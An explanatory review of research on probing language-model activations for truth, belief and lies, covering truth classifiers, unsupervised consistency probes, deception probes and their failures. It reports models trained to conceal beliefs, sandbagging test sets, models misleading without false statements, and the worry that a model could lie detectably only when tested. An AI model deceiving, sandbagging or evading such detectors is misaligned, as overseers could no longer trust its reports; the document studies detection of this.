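Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They trained a classifier with three hidden layers on activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy on the best layer averaged 71 per cent for the language model OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B. The same kind of classifier trained on BERT's vectors reached only 54 per cent. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, also gave 54 per cent accuracy.

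The classifier's output depended on more than how probable a sentence was. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", which is longer and less common. But the classifier gave the first a 3 per cent chance of being true and the second a 62 per cent chance.

The classifier did less well on 245 factual statements that OPT had written. Using the layer that had worked best before, it was 60 per cent accurate, and it called about 70 per cent of the statements true. Azaria and Mitchell then used some of the statements to set a stricter cut-off, and the best layer reached 71 per cent accuracy on the rest. They suspected that the classifier was accepting any plausible statement, so it may have been tracking plausibility instead of truth.

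### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and records the activations for both. To hide which answer is which, it subtracts the average activations of all the yes versions from each yes version, and does the same for the no versions. A probe then gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

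L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. For instance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. These averages exclude a sixth model, which had been trained on most of the datasets. One test added questions with wrong answers to the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of the method's probe went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The probe therefore detected something that the misleading examples had left intact, as one would expect if the model had knowledge it was not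 expressing.

But properties other than truth also satisfy the loss. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it has a loss of zero. The probabilities that a statement is true and commonly believed, and that it is false or not commonly believed, also always add up to 1. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* concludes that consistency can't single out truth, however strictly researchers enforce it.

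Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on the model LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The probes had very low loss but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. The lowest possible score is 50 because the method doesn't determine which end of the direction counts as true. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. On one layer they gave an average of 0.99 to the sentences without "not" and 0.01 to those with it. Subtracting the average activations was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that even when the subtraction removes the most prominent difference, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

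### Why "not" breaks a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30b. Its accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per cent on negations of those facts, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to its training data, its accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

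A hypothetical layer with two activations illustrates how a probe can do worse than chance. The first tracks truth, and the second tracks whether the words are closely associated.

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |

The two activations agree on the first two statements, so a probe can use either. A probe with weights (1, 2) scores these statements 3 and −3 and gets both right, but it scores the negated statements 1 and −1 and gets both wrong. The true vector minus the false vector is (2, 2) for the affirmative pair and (2, −2) for the negated pair, so the two differences are at right angles. Averaging them gives (2, 0), which no longer includes association.

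*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the directions that separate true from false statements in Llama 2. In some layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction for their negations, but the two aligned in later layers. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in that model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. The truth direction seems to become more general as models grow.

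Marks and Tegmark used simple statements whose truth or falsity the models had very probably learned. They trained probes on pairs of opposite statements, the approach supported by the invented example. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with over 95 per cent accuracy in both larger models. The team also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text. These could not reliably separate true from false statements, and they did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were improbable.

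They also tested whether the models used the direction. They gave a model a few translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a false one to label, and added a direction to the activations at the end of that last statement. With D as the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, the effect was

(D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 1 means that the model was as confident in labeling the edited false statements true as it was for actual true statements. The team computed two directions in the 13-billion-weight model from statements about cities and their negations. The average vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones had an effect of 0.85. The direction from logistic regression had an effect of only 0.33, although the two classified the translations about equally well. One would expect such a gap from Haufe and colleagues' distinction between a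 decoder's weights and the pattern it detects.

The direction for probable wording, computed from averages in the same way, had an effect of 0.70, which weakens the case that the intervention changed the model's representation of truth. The test separated truth from probability poorly because the two had a correlation of 0.95 across its translations. Repeating the edits on negated translations, where the correlation was −0.89, would be much more informative. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

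*Truth is Universal* offers a remedy for the problem with negation. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), it uses one direction for truth and another for polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. *Truth is Universal* reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 95 per cent on more complex lies. The failure on "not" was therefore a fault in particular probes. Several other properties also correlate with truth.

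### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed conditions under which it would be useful to call an internal state a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require four things, each of which comes in degrees:

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic, and rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning doesn't change it.
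- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief in deciding what to write.

Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model succeeds. Uniformity is on it partly because it helps researchers. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but researchers then couldn't use what they learned from statements about cities to find out what the model believed about its own goals.

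| Experiment | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Fair on new topics | Fails on negation | Fair across six topics | Not tested |
| Burns and colleagues | Fair | Built into training, but negation alone can satisfy it | Some transfer between tasks | Not tested |
| Marks and Tegmark | High on simple statements | Good in later layers of larger models | Good, from numbers to Spanish words | Changes TRUE and FALSE labels |

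The last entry falls short of the test Herrmann and Levinstein describe. They imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. A researcher shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that state to give advice. If the shift only changes whether the model labels a sentence true or false, the state may represent the correct answer to a true-or-false question and need not guide anything else the model does.

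### Lies on request

Most researchers in this area define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A lie detector therefore needs examples in which researchers know what the model believes, and they usually get these by telling a model to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes its examples from a collection called Liars' Bench, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right, so every lie in the data comes with an instruction to lie.

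Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the best-known probe of this kind in 2025. Their training data paired each factual sentence with two prompts, one calling for honesty and the other for deception. They cut off the last few words of each sentence so that the honest and deceptive examples differed only in the prompt. They then tested the probe on different situations, including role play, concealment of insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). On the role-play set, they reported that the probe caught 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary ones.

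Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set that threshold using the scores of individual words, although the probe judges a response by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent. This is still far better than chance, and most of the test situations differ a good deal from the training data. But the probe was scored against a judge's labels of deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which uses four of the same test sets, takes its labels from GPT-4o, another language model.

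There is some evidence that different models encode deception in similar ways. *Rift* (2026) describes each activation vector by its similarity to 48 shared reference points, which makes different models comparable. A probe built on Qwen models then detected lies in two other families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The prompts for lies were longer than those for honesty, but transfer between languages persisted when neutral filler made the lengths equal. However, the similarity may be in how the models respond to prompts that ask for a lie.

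The evidence that models use what these probes detect is more mixed. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares lies that models tell on request with lies they tell unprompted, and reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together.

### Lies from training

Safety researchers worry most about the lies a model would tell if training had taught it to hide what it is doing. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that many models built to imitate this may not be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat the words as a reflex.

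They therefore trained 13 models to hold a belief and deny it. Some treated the user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The hidden belief appeared in the models' written reasoning, and the team also looked for it in tasks outside the training data. One model, asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. The stronger of the two base models showed the trained assumption in 78 per cent of such cases.

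The team then compared detectors on these models and on models it had simply told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Lies on request (%) | Lies from training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 85 | 52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 81 | 65 |
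| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85 | 50 |

The probes' scores dropped for different reasons. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe also scored 50 per cent when a prompt, rather than training, made a model conceal the user's gender, so it does badly on this kind of lie in general. The "did you lie?" probe scored 85 per cent with the prompted model, which suggests that training caused its drop. A poorly placed threshold also explains part of the first probe's result, since that probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75 per cent of the time.

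A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 82 per cent on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, so the test favoured this detector. They describe the problem as circular, because testing a lie detector requires already knowing that a model is lying, and establishing that requires another lie detector.

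A model's behaviour gives some evidence of what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attributes a belief to a model when its answers to related questions are consistent, and finds that larger models pass this check more often. The French translation is even better evidence, because the belief shows up in a task where the model isn't asked about it. Neither method helps identify a belief that a model conceals in all its behaviour.

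### Whose belief?

Role play raises the question of whether a model has a single set of beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The paper counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this standard, a model playing the flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even if it has temporarily adopted the character's view.

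That is a reasonable choice for safety, since a user hears the same falsehood either way. But the choice matters, because a probe that is a good detector under one definition could be a bad one under the other. The team tested eight earlier probes on true and false answers that followed the same character prompt, so the probes could not use the prompt to tell the answers apart, and many of them failed.

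To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests, each of which separates truth from another property that a probe might be detecting. In the first, a scoring rule and worked examples make false answers more probable. In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes something false but has no instruction to say it. In the third, the model is told to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

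A ninth probe, which von Klinski and colleagues trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three tests. So better training data can eliminate rival explanations that researchers have thought of. But the team discarded questions on which the assistant disagreed with the accepted answer, so these tests cannot distinguish what the model believes from what is generally accepted as true.

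### Does the model know it is being tested?

AI companies have also begun to use activations to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with its descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. These readings are weaker evidence of belief than truth probes, because researchers can check a truth probe against a reference such as an atlas but have no independent record of suspicions a model does not state.

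One could take transcripts in which a model says it suspects a test, and check whether the probe indicates suspicion before the model mentions it. One could also vary how artificial a prompt looks independently of whether its text gives any reason to expect a test. To check whether the model uses the signal the probe reads, one could remove that signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the signal were a belief about being tested.

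Probe results from one company's models may not hold for another's. Cooney and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, in which probes similar to those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Cooney and colleagues also warn that a model able to recognise when lie detectors are being tested might tell lies that are easier to detect in those tests than in ordinary use.

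### When is prediction enough?

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* compares a probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. She can forecast the market accurately by reversing his advice. Her forecasts depend entirely on what he tells her, but he doesn't believe them and would never buy shares based on them. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate predictions from a model's activations without finding anything the model believes.

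For some purposes, a probe doesn't need to find what a model believes. Suppose a company has a million responses to check, of which 1,000 are lies, and a probe that catches 73 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. If those rates hold, reviewers can find 730 of the lies by reading about 10,700 responses instead of a million, though most of the responses they read will be honest.

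Detecting deception that involves no false statement would still require other tools. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Even a perfect probe for falsity can't be expected to react to such a response.

Belief matters when a company wants to argue that a model is safe because of what it does not believe. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming that there is less than a 5 per cent chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. A probe's failure to detect this belief would support that claim only if the probe rarely missed the belief in models that had it. Measuring how often the probe misses it requires capable models that hide such a goal, and researchers don't have any. They do have models trained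 to conceal simpler things, and on those the best probe in Cooney and colleagues' comparison scored 65 per cent.
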